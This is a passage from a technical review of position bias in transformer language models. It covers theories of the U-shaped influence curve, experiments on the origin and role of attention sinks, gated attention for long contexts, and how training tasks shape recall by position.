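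Removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 left the curve almost unchanged, again with a rank correlation of 0.99, as the theory predicts. RoPE rotates queries and keys, but random vectors with no preferred direction have the same distribution after any rotation, so attention stays nearly even. RoPE therefore cannot cause the U-shaped curve in an untrained network.

The two correlations are weaker evidence for the right-hand side of the U than they appear. A rank correlation compares only the order of the positions, and the predicted spike covers one position out of 2,048. A theory that predicted only a fall in influence from start to finish, with no spike, would have had a correlation only about 0.003 lower. The evidence for the spike comes from the measured curves, which have it both with and without RoPE.

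Chowdhury then compared the untrained network with the trained Qwen2-0.5B on 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset. In both, influence was U-shaped across the input. The ratio of highest to lowest influence was about 100 before training and about 1,000 after it. After training, the spike on the last token was also spread over the final 10 to 15% of the input.

Training also made influence depend on the text. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the trained model's curve spiked sharply at the joins, while the untrained model's curve stayed smooth.

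Chowdhury reads the comparison as evidence that training fails to overcome a bias built into the design. One proposed reason is that the error signals used in training travel back along the same routes, so middle positions receive weaker signals and the model learns to use them more slowly. In a short training run from random weights, the valley became deeper relative to the end. But the run had only 100 steps of one 2,048-token sequence each, or about 200,000 tokens in total, while full training uses trillions.

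A similar curve before and after training does not show that the initial shape causes the final one. Training made the valley ten times deeper, and it might have produced a U even from a flat starting curve. An experiment could test this by training several networks with different starting curves on the same text, for instance by varying the strength of their residual connections. If the architecture determines the final curve, the differences between the networks should remain after training.

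### Residual strength in trained models

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, by Hanna Herasimchyk and colleagues at the University of Hamburg, starts from trained models instead. The team measured how much attention and the residual connection each contributed in every layer of ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For example, if the existing vectors have length 10 and attention adds vectors of length 2 in the same direction, attention's share of the layer's output is one sixth by their formula. They combined these shares with each model's mask and positional encoding to predict its influence curve, then compared the prediction with the measured curve.

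The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the input's length. Leaving out the residual connection gave an error of 0.62, and giving attention and the residual connection equal shares in every layer gave 0.60. Using the measured shares reduced the error to 0.09, or about 23 tokens in these 256-token inputs. With 2,048-token inputs, the ten models' errors were between 0.04 and 0.16.

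The poor result for equal shares fits the four-token table, in which ten layers with $\alpha = 0.5$ sent nearly all the influence to the start. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved, under bounds like those in the earlier theorem, that influence collapses onto the first token as depth grows if the sum of $\lambda_t$, attention's share in layer $t$, over all layers is infinite, and does not if the sum is finite. Any constant share, however small, therefore leads to collapse eventually. The same is true in Chowdhury's model, where the spike at the end has weight $(1-\alpha)^H$. With $H = 24$ layers, that weight is 0.08 when $\alpha = 0.1$ but 0.00000006 when $\alpha = 0.5$.

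The Hamburg team also intervened in six models, multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 while leaving the residual connection unchanged. They predicted beforehand how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to rule out chance. The changes were usually smaller than predicted. In Qwen2.5-7B, weakening attention raised the last 26 tokens' share of the influence by 2.2 percentage points, compared with a predicted 5.3. This is causal evidence that the balance between attention and the residual connection shapes the influence curve of a trained model.

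It is weaker evidence that the design alone is responsible. The measured shares come from training, and for models with RoPE the prediction also uses their trained attention patterns. For these reasons, Chowdhury called an earlier version's claim about architecture partially circular. The models with ALiBi provide a cleaner test, because the team removed all content from their attention logits and kept only the mask and the distance penalty. The error for Falcon-RW-7B was still only 0.03, though training had set the balance between attention and the residual connection in these models too.

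Both groups' mathematics allows for a network with no U. Herasimchyk and colleagues constructed a three-token example in which the last token gives 98% of its attention to the second, and the second gives 99% to itself. With a total attention share of 2, the three tokens have 2%, 84% and 14% of the influence, respectively. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion using a model with continuous depth. In their analysis, the mask can strengthen the start and the residual connection can preserve an existing advantage at the end, but whether a U appears depends on the network's weights and the data.

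### Influence is not retrieval

The spike at the end of Chowdhury's curve is one token wide. In a retrieval test, the last token belongs to the question or to the formatting after it, so the needed fact is never there. Influence is lowest just before the spike, at token 3 in the four-token example with $\alpha = 0.5$. Taken literally, the theory for untrained networks therefore predicts that the last document in a list is the worst place for an answer, but tests usually find that it is one of the best.

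Something must therefore widen the advantage at the end, and positional encoding is one candidate. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that, all else being equal, an encoding that favours recent tokens shifts influence towards the end. The comparison with and without RoPE does not contradict this, because it covers only random queries and keys. Training gives queries and keys preferred directions, and RoPE can then make attention depend on distance. Chowdhury's experiment does not fully support the remark that efforts to flatten positional encodings rest on a misunderstanding of the network's geometry, and elsewhere in the paper Chowdhury denies claiming that such changes are useless.

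The choice of texts also matters. Chowdhury's sequences were documents cut off at 2,048 tokens, so the model was generally continuing a passage, not answering a question about an earlier fact. The next word of an ordinary document depends mostly on recent text, so the middle should have little influence on a model that predicts it well. The same model might respond strongly to the middle if asked about a fact there.

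Chowdhury's measure also does not single out the right answer. To save computation, it adds up the output scores of all the words in the vocabulary and records how much the sum responds to each input token. This makes little difference in an untrained network, where influence has the same positional shape for every word. It could matter in a trained network, because raising every word's score equally changes the sum but not the prediction. Herasimchyk and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the probability of the predicted word. They also blanked out input tokens one at a time and recorded how the predicted word's score changed. Their predictions were almost as accurate on this test, with an average error of 0.10, so the influence curve is not just an artefact of gradients. Its link to retrieval accuracy remains untested, and they leave that to future work.

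The assumption of even attention is most clearly wrong when retrieval succeeds. A trained head that finds a needle can give it most of its attention weight at any position, and one such head can carry the fact past any number of layers that average over the other tokens. That may be why influence can differ a thousandfold across positions in the trained Qwen2-0.5B, while large current models lose only about two points of accuracy between their best and worst positions. The derivation also omits feed-forward layers, which matters less for an untrained network, since the measured Qwen2 had them and still matched the formula. In a trained network, these layers process each token according to its content, and the derivation doesn't describe how that affects retrieval.

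In *Sparse attention 7*, Ziming Liu (2026) trained a separate small network for each position to return the token at that position from an input of ten random tokens, without positional encoding. Networks with one layer of causal attention could return only the last token. Those with two or three layers could also return the first, but middle tokens remained difficult even for networks trained only to retrieve them. This supports the idea that stacked causal attention makes middle tokens hard to retrieve.

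But these networks already did well at the end of the input without residual connections or feed-forward layers. Learned attention can apparently produce that advantage without the residual connection that Chowdhury's explanation requires. When Liu added both components, the long stretch of poor performance in the middle gave way to an irregular, spiky curve. Liu does not report the effect of each separately, so it is unclear which one helped. The experiment, with ten tokens and one head per layer, is also very different from a language model. Still, it gives a reason not to infer the behaviour of a full transformer from its attention layers alone.

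The theory also explains little about how the curve changes with length. Its formula depends on relative position, depth and the strength of the residual connection, but not on the size of the context window, so it provides no reason for the advantage at the start to fade as the window fills. Experiments that alter the mask or the attention weights of a trained model can better show how much of the accuracy curve the design controls.

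### Whether the theory explains attention sinks

The mathematics does not support Chowdhury's claim that the steep rise at the start of the curve is the true origin of attention sinks, which the network's geometry forces before training uses them. It assumes that every token spreads its attention evenly, so there are no sinks. The last token of a 2,048-token input gives the first token a weight of about 0.0005, the same as any other. The first token's influence comes from the many indirect routes through later tokens. In the four-token example with ten layers and no residual connection, the first token supplies 99.7% of the last token's final vector, even though the last token never gives it a weight above 0.25.

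Conversely, BERT's separator tokens received very large attention weights but contributed little. An account of sinks has to explain the large weights, and a large influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

Wu and colleagues have better evidence for a link. They extended their theorem to two other masks. With a sliding window, in which each token sees only a fixed number of recent tokens, influence still converges on the first token of the whole input, though more slowly. With a prefix mask, which makes an opening group of tokens visible to every token, influence converges on the whole group. Sinks in large language models follow the same pattern, forming on the first token under a sliding window and on all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask.

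Wu and colleagues reproduced this in small networks trained on data with no position bias, counting how often a token received more than a fifth of another token's attention. Changing the mask moved the sinks, so the mask at least helps to determine where they form. But these networks had been trained, and a network that spreads its attention evenly has no sinks, so the large attention weights must develop during training. Experiments on the origin of sinks have looked for their cause there.

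## What creates attention sinks, and models built without them

A language model has no attention sinks when training begins. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained a small Llama-style model for 20,000 steps and saw a sink form on the first token between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In large trained models, the first token can receive nearly half of all attention, so sinks are an obvious possible cause when a model misses a fact.

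### How researchers found and measure sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to run indefinitely on limited memory. A model stores the key and value of every token it has read, and the simplest way to limit this store is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a 65,000-token book, its perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens it is choosing between, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

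Discarding the first tokens disrupts prediction because softmax rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to one. If a head gives 90% of its weight to the first token, deleting that token multiplies every other weight by ten, which produces outputs unlike those the later layers received in training. Keeping the first four tokens restores fluent prediction, but the model still cannot retrieve a fact from the tokens it has discarded.

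Gu and colleagues turned the observation into a metric. For an input of $T$ tokens, they average the attention weight that a head gives to position $k$ over all the tokens that can see it, then count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\bar a_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \bar a_k > \epsilon}{\text{number of heads}}$$

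The measurements mostly used $T = 64$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$. With these settings, 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL had a sink on the first token. On random tokens, the figure for Llama-3-8B was still 91%.

The metric depends on input length. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first of 64 tokens an average weight of 0.07, far below the threshold. With 16 tokens the average is 0.21, so at a threshold of 0.2 the same head would count as having a sink. The metric also ignores the value vectors, so it doesn't measure how much the sink contributes to the head's output.

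### What a sink is for

Xiao and colleagues proposed that sinks form because softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, so any surplus attention has to go somewhere. They suggested that it goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it. Gu and colleagues tested the role of softmax by training models with up to 1 billion parameters in which a head's weights did not have to sum to 1, and no sinks formed. They also found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B were much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds little to the model's calculations.

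Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, a special marker at the beginning of the input. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

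Their own account is that sinks slow the mixing of information across the whole network. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A sink slows this because a head that attends to a token with a short value vector leaves the other tokens' vectors almost unchanged. In the simplified network of the previous section, this would mean a smaller $\alpha$, the share of a layer's output that comes through attention. The two accounts are compatible, since tokens mix less when many heads do nothing.

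To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's internal vectors when they removed the start token. But removing a token that was always present in training may disturb a model in other ways, and in their small models the disturbance was large. When training always placed a start token first, 91% of heads had a sink on it. Removing the token cut that share to 0.05% but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without a start token, 65% of heads formed a sink on whatever token came first.

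A cleaner experiment varied only the length of the training texts. Models with about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens, formed almost no sinks when the texts were 128 tokens long and many more when they were longer. That fits the theory, because longer texts allow more mixing. The Llama 3.1 models also fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence because they differ in depth, width and number of heads. At a strict threshold of 0.8, the share of heads with a sink was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

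Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may be necessary for capable long-context models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found ways to suppress sinks without making a model worse at predicting text, which is evidence that models don't need them, at least for ordinary prediction. In their account, a sink adjusts how much each head contributes and biases some heads towards nearby words.

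A third possibility, that sinks store a summary of the text, is unlikely. The causal mask prevents the first token's vector from containing anything about later tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trained classifiers to identify a passage's topic, out of four, from the vector at a single position. At the strongest sinks in Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

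### Why the first token

The first token differs from later ones in three ways: it is often a special start token, it has the first position in the positional encoding, and the mask lets it attend only to itself. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) changed these properties one at a time in open models that use RoPE. Their main tests used 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each and the 0.3 threshold.

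They first swapped the start token with the sixteenth token. In Llama-2-7B, 76% of heads then had a sink at position 16, up from almost none. But 92% still had one at position 1, which now held an ordinary token, so most heads had both. In Mistral-7B, the sink mostly moved with the start token. The share of heads with a sink at position 1 fell from 98% to 17%, and the share with one at position 16 rose to 64%. Both the start token and the first position can therefore produce a sink, and how much each matters varies between models.

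The remaining two tests left out the start token to isolate the effect of position. In one, Kiya and colleagues rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position. If RoPE's treatment of the first position created the sink, this change should have weakened it. In the other, they forced the sixteenth token to give all its attention to itself in every layer, as the first token has to.

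| Model | Position 1, normal | Position 1, key's RoPE index changed | Position 16, normal | Position 16, attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.007 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.000 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.037 | 0.15 |

Changing the RoPE index hardly altered the sink, except in Mistral, where the sink grew. Forcing the sixteenth token to attend to itself created a new sink. The forced weight is one of 49 in the metric's average and adds only 0.02, too little to explain the new sink. The other 48 weights come from later tokens, whose attention Kiya and colleagues did not change. This is causal evidence that self-attention can create a sink in these models, though the new sinks were moderate. In Llama-2-7B, hardly any head gave position 16 more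 than half of its attention.

The effect arises early in the network. Forcing self-attention in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, while forcing it in three middle or late layers produced almost none.

Kiya and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call value-non-mixing. An ordinary token receives a weighted average of many value vectors from each head. The first token has only itself to attend to, so $a_{11} = 1$ and the head's output is simply

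$$o_1 = v_1.$$

They propose that this unmixed output in the early layers leads later layers to develop both the sink and massive activations, which are a few extremely large numbers in the token's vector.

To separate the effect of unmixed values from that of self-attention, the experimenters used inputs that repeat one token. The value vectors are then identical, so any weighted average of them equals that same vector, however a head distributes its attention. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position, but no single token was a sink because attention was spread over the identical tokens. When the experimenters inserted one different token near the start, the values after it were mixed again, and the sinks and massive activations were largely confined to the positions before it. If the different token came third, the first two tokens shared the role of sink. In that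 case, 68% of heads in Llama-2-7B gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, but only 8% gave it more than 0.5.

Qwen2-7B followed the same pattern as the two Llama models, but support for the hypothesis is weaker in Mistral and Pythia-1B. Mistral's response was small. In Pythia-1B, the repeated-token inputs produced almost no sink, although forcing self-attention had created a sink in 47% of its heads, so something besides unmixed values must matter in that model.

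The experiments also used short inputs, which limits what they show. Kiya and colleagues repeated the forced self-attention test with up to 256 tokens and still found sinks at position 16, but the share of heads with sinks there fell to 75% in Llama-2-7B and 33% in Pythia-1B. They did not measure accuracy or test inputs of many thousands of tokens, where models miss facts. The RoPE test changed only the first token's key, so it does not rule out every role for RoPE.

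Ruscio and colleagues also saw the sink follow the start token when they moved that token. But when they replaced it with a random uncommon token in Llama-3.2-1B, the sink nearly vanished. This conflicts with Kiya and colleagues' finding of strong sinks without a start token in the 3-billion-parameter version. The two teams used different model sizes, input lengths and measures of sink strength, and uncommon tokens may behave differently from ordinary text.

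### A different circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the sink forms in GPT-2, which adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with a few very large values, and later heads convert that signal into the first token's key. This key closely matches the query bias, a fixed vector that GPT-2 adds to every query, so the first token gets a high attention logit from every later token, whatever the text.

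The tests of each step used the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 300 examples of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of the input to position 1.

| Change | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 0.017 |
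| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap only the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the three key dimensions with the largest signals | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key dimensions | 0.563 |

Replacing the position vector removed the sink completely. Position 1 then received half the attention it would get from an even spread, which is about 0.034 on this measure. The controls show that the first token's identity doesn't matter and that the three key dimensions matter because of the signal they carry.

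The result also limits the account of Kiya and colleagues, because it is evidence that self-attention at the first position is not enough to create a sink in every transformer. After the position vector was replaced, GPT-2's first token still attended only to itself, so its values stayed unmixed, but it was no longer a sink.

Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each part of GPT-2's circuit is missing from some other architecture that still has sinks. The Llama models, for instance, have no query bias and no position vectors. Different circuits can therefore produce sinks, and a fix that works in one model may fail in another.

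Massive activations are common to many of these circuits but don't fully account for sinks either. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed a single number in the first token's vector in Llama-3.2-1B. This removed the massive activations and cut the token's share of attention in the next layer from 89% to about 46%, a large effect that still left a strong sink. Sun and colleagues also changed how the model normalises its vectors, which removed the massive activations but kept the sinks.

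### Whether sinks harm retrieval

A sink that takes half of a head's attention seems to leave only half for the text. But it takes the same proportion from every other token. If the sink has logit $b$ and a value vector close to zero, the head's output is

$$o = g \sum_j \hat a_j v_j, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where the sums run over all the other tokens and $\hat a_j$ are the weights they would have without the sink. The sink makes the output smaller but leaves its direction and the ranking of the tokens unchanged, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves for a sink term added to the softmax denominator.

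The factor $g$ also changes with the text. Suppose a sink has a logit of 8 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens have logits of 0. The sink takes 75% of the weight, and the head contributes little. If the text also contains a needle with a logit of 10, the needle takes 85% and the sink 11%. If the needle is a weaker match, with a logit of 7, it takes 22% and the sink 59%. The head then passes on a fainter signal, which later layers may lose.

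The same arithmetic suggests that a sink may be too weak in long inputs. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens and no needle, the sink's share of attention falls from 75% to 23%, so a head that should stay idle starts to add an average of irrelevant text. It is an open question whether this causes errors in real models, since training may give the sink a higher logit.

Observations of failing heads are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In the paper that introduced retrieval heads, these heads often attended to the first token when the model missed the needle. The sink may have drawn attention away from the needle, or it may have received that attention because the head had already failed to match the needle. Experiments that disrupt the sink are more informative. In the recall experiments mentioned earlier, disrupting the sink reduced recall in small models, which suggests that those models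 used their sinks.

### Removing the sink with a gate

The best-known models without sinks come from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They added a gate to the output of each attention head:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W),$$

where $x_i$ is the current token's vector, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The function $\sigma$ turns each gate score into a number between 0 and 1. A head with nothing useful to contribute can close its gate, so it no longer needs a token on which to put its surplus attention.

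In a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, the gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer, it fell from 83% to 4%. The gates were closed most of the time, with an average value of 0.116.

The evidence on long inputs comes from other models, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Qiu and colleagues trained these models further on texts of 32,000 tokens, then used YaRN, which rescales RoPE's rotations, to extend the context window to 128,000 tokens without training on longer text. They tested the models on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks that vary the number and kind of needles.

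| Input length | Standard model | Gated model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 tokens, after YaRN | 31.7 | 58.8 |

At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 27 points higher than the standard model. But before the extension, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks may not hurt performance within the trained length. When YaRN changed the standard model's rotations, its score at 32,000 tokens fell by 42 points, so most of its weakness at 128,000 tokens was already present at the shorter length. The gate mainly seems to have helped the model cope with altered position information.

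Qiu and colleagues suggest that the standard model relies on its sinks to control attention, and that the sinks adapt badly when the rotary position encoding changes. If so, strengthening the sinks again after the context extension should restore some of the lost accuracy. This experiment would test the sinks' role directly, which comparing two separately trained models does not do.

Besides removing the sink, the gate gives each head a more flexible output, makes training more stable and improves short-text performance. Qiu and colleagues' variants help separate some of these effects. The full gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. A gate that could never close below one half achieved nearly half of that improvement, though the first token still received 45% of the attention. A gate on the value vectors achieved more than three quarters of the improvement while leaving 30% of the attention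 on the first token. Much of the gain in ordinary prediction therefore doesn't depend on removing the sink. There are no RULER scores for these variants, so we can't tell from them whether the same is true of the gain on long inputs.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared the output of attention before and after the gate in a Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters. It divided the output into patterns across tokens and measured how closely each matched the pattern that sinks produce. The gate reduced the energy of the most sink-like patterns to 4.7% of its original level and that of the least sink-like to 4.4%. After a correction for overall size, the most sink-like patterns had weakened more, keeping 74% compared with 95% for the least sink-like. The gate thus shrinks nearly everything a head produces but acts somewhat selectively on sinks. According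 to a 2026 survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, researchers still poorly understand how gating disrupts sinks during training.

The RULER scores also don't show where in the input the gated model improved. It might have improved most in the middle, flattening a U-shaped accuracy curve, or equally at every position, so the result cannot link attention sinks to facts lost in the middle.

### Newer designs with million-token windows

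*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reviews what happened when developers took these ideas further. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a million-token window, uses gated softmax attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running memory instead of a key and value for every token. The model has no positional encoding.

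Such a design could remove the sink and still use the text unevenly, because a fixed-size memory has to discard or overwrite information as the input grows. Rizwan and colleagues found no measurements showing whether this happens. The evidence on gated attention covers inputs only up to 128,000 tokens, and the Kimi K3 report includes benchmark scores at a million tokens but no data on sinks.

Their own experiments used networks of about 1 million parameters on inputs of up to 768 tokens, far too small to fill the gap. The gate reduced attention to the first token from 32% to 26%, but this drop was smaller than the variation between three runs of the standard network, which ranged from 9% to 46%. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69. The networks with linear layers never learned the retrieval task.

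Comparing training objectives gave a clearer result. The standard network gave 31.6% of its attention to the first token when trained to predict every token, but only 4.9% when trained to predict just the answer to the final question. Recall was similar, at 32.0% and 33.3% respectively, so the larger sink had no noticeable effect on it. This is a weak test, though, because neither network had learned the task well. Picking one of the four values in the input at random would have scored 25%.

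## Models trained from scratch on memory tasks

Position effects may also come from what a model has to retrieve during training. Nikolaus Salvatore, Hao Wang and Qiong Zhang of Rutgers University tested this idea in their 2025 paper *Lost in the Middle*, the source of the recall experiments mentioned earlier. People who memorise a list also remember its start and end best, and some psychologists see this as a sensible response to what people usually need to recall. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that language models respond in a similar way to their training text, some of which requires information from anywhere in the input and some of which mainly requires the most recent part.

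### Free recall and running span

The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from random weights, so no earlier training on ordinary text could affect the results. Each input was a list of 64 random nouns, and each model went through 100,000 lists 25 times. In free recall, the model had to output all the nouns in any order. In running span, a cue after the list gave a number $n$ from 1 to 7, and the model had to output the last $n$ nouns. A combined task required both.

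| Task | GPT-2 Small and Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Near-perfect accuracy; recall begins at the start of the list | The same |
| Running span | Higher accuracy for nouns closer to the end | The same |
| Combined (accuracy on the full list) | U-shaped | Nearly flawless; recall begins at either end |

The combined task puts no extra weight on the start of the list. If every value of $n$ is equally likely, a trial requires the last noun twice, the seventh from last 1.14 times on average, and each earlier noun once. The extra weight on the last seven nouns can explain GPT-2's high accuracy at the end of the list, but its high accuracy at the start must have another cause. By contrast, the small attention-only networks described earlier produced a U-shaped curve only when their training data put answers at both ends, though none of them trained on this mix of tasks.

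The errors in the middle of GPT-2's U-shaped curve probably reflect limited capacity or training, with the mix of the two demands affecting where they fall. Salvatore and colleagues call the U an optimal adaptation to those demands, but a model that recalled every noun would satisfy both, and Llama nearly did.

Llama's U-shaped curve appeared mainly in which noun it recalled first. This measure is sensitive because the training answers listed the nouns in random order, so they did not favour starting with any particular one. If the model always outputs its most probable word, a tiny preference is enough to decide where it begins. The result shows that the combined task changed Llama's behaviour, but not that Llama was less able to retrieve nouns from the middle.

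The weaker effect in Llama fits the general trend for larger models to show smaller effects, but size may not be the reason. Across four languages, Li and colleagues found an average gap between the best and worst positions of 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Llama and GPT-2 Large are much closer in size, at 1 billion and about 0.8 billion parameters, and they also encode position differently.

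In the combined task, the model lists the last few nouns before it lists all 64, so it may be able to copy those nouns from its own output. A second experiment, closer to ordinary next-word prediction, makes this less of a concern. The models saw a list of 64 symbols, then a short stretch repeated from it, and had to predict the symbols that came next in the list. After the list "# G 9 K 4", for example, the cue "G 9" calls for "K 4". When the stretches came evenly from the whole list, or mostly from its end, accuracy was close to its maximum. When each trial included one stretch of each kind, accuracy by list position formed a clear U for both GPT-2 models and a much smaller one for Llama.

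Salvatore and colleagues changed the training task while keeping the architecture the same, and the accuracy curve changed. This is causal evidence that the training task affects the curve. The evidence is limited to small models and lists of 64 items, which are hundreds of times shorter than the inputs in which large models miss facts.

### A recurrent network and T5

To find the source of the preference for the start, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads items one at a time and updates a running summary, recalled the start of the list almost perfectly and usually began with the first noun. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every item attend to every other, was about equally accurate across list positions and about equally likely to begin recall at any of them.

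They conclude that a preference for the start requires both a task that demands the whole list and one-way processing. The comparison can't establish this, because T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask. For example, it has a separate encoder and decoder, and it encodes position differently. Training the same transformer with and without a causal mask would be a cleaner test. The conclusion also doesn't extend to all tasks, since the encoder models that turn documents into vectors favour the start without a causal mask.

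The recurrent network has no causal attention layers, so it does show that the routes through stacked causal attention are not the only possible source of a start advantage. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) provides a similar example in a state-space model, which carries information forward in a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. Mamba also recalled early and late items best, and disrupting certain channels of its memory impaired recall of early items but not of recent ones. The loss in the middle was larger when every fact in the list used the same relation, "likes", than when the relations varied, so similarity between the facts also mattered.

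### Disrupting the attention sink

Attention sinks formed in all the tasks, including running span, which never requires recall of the first nouns. A sink therefore does not create a start advantage by itself. To see what the sinks contributed, Salvatore and colleagues applied dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero, to the attention layers in which average attention to the first token exceeded 0.8.

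In free recall, accuracy fell most for the first noun but also fell across the rest of the list. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve. In running span, the drop was much smaller and not statistically significant. Llama was less affected than GPT-2. It lost accuracy only near the start in free recall and the combined task, and the symbol task with evenly drawn stretches showed no significant drop.

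The U-shaped accuracy curve disappeared because accuracy at the start fell. Accuracy in the middle also fell instead of improving, so the result does not support the idea that attention sinks make models miss facts in the middle.

As a control, the team disrupted attention at other positions in GPT-2 Small. Each disruption reduced recall of the item at that position and its immediate neighbours, whereas disrupting the first position reduced recall throughout the list. This suggests that the first position has an unusual role, but the disruptions probably differed greatly in size. Removing a token that receives 80% of a head's attention is a much larger change than removing one that receives 1%. If the head also rescales its remaining weights, as happened when Llama-2-13B's first tokens were discarded, the change could disturb later layers whether or not the sink helps with retrieval.

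Dropout on whole layers disrupts anything else those layers do, as well as their attention sinks. Applying it to the same number of layers without strong sinks would help to separate the two effects. The running span result suggests that the damage was selective, but a damaged model may still do well on that task because it has to find at most seven nouns, all just before the cue.

### The demands of ordinary text

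The explanation applies to ordinary language models only if their training text makes similar demands, and nobody has shown that it does. There is much stronger evidence that the text demands recent information. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on words they could predict correctly and confidently from the full preceding text, and measured how much of that text they needed. In sequences of up to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

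The remaining predictions draw unevenly on the input. In long documents, the number of predictions that needed a given length of text fell to between a quarter and about a third of its previous value each time that length doubled. Free recall, by contrast, needs every item equally. But Vakilian and colleagues excluded words that the models failed to predict, and some of those may depend on distant facts.

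Developers also add training tasks that require a model to use distant parts of its input. According to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), distant passages in natural text are often only weakly related, so Alibaba's Qwen team added artificial tasks, such as filling in a missing segment. The mix of short-range and long-range tasks in a modern model's training is therefore partly a design choice and may differ between models with similar architectures.

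Training on ordinary text may also directly teach models to favour the start. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, point out that news articles put key information first. In MS MARCO, a dataset widely used to train search models, relevant passages also cluster near the start of documents. A start advantage learned from such data would not require an even demand or one-way processing.

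### Retraining changes the curve

Yu and colleagues tested how training data affects eight models that represent a document as a single vector for search. They generated questions that could be answered from only the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article, and trained each model on one of these sets or on an even mix. The training sets each had about 41,000 examples and the same distribution of document lengths.

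All eight models became best at finding evidence in the part of the document emphasised in training. After training on beginnings, Qwen3-0.6B's ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for evidence near the start and 0.41 for evidence late in the passage. After training on ends, the scores were 0.42 and 0.70. Training on the middle produced the highest scores there, reversing the usual U-shaped pattern. With the even mix, Qwen3-0.6B's worst position scored 7% below its best, compared with 41% after training on ends.

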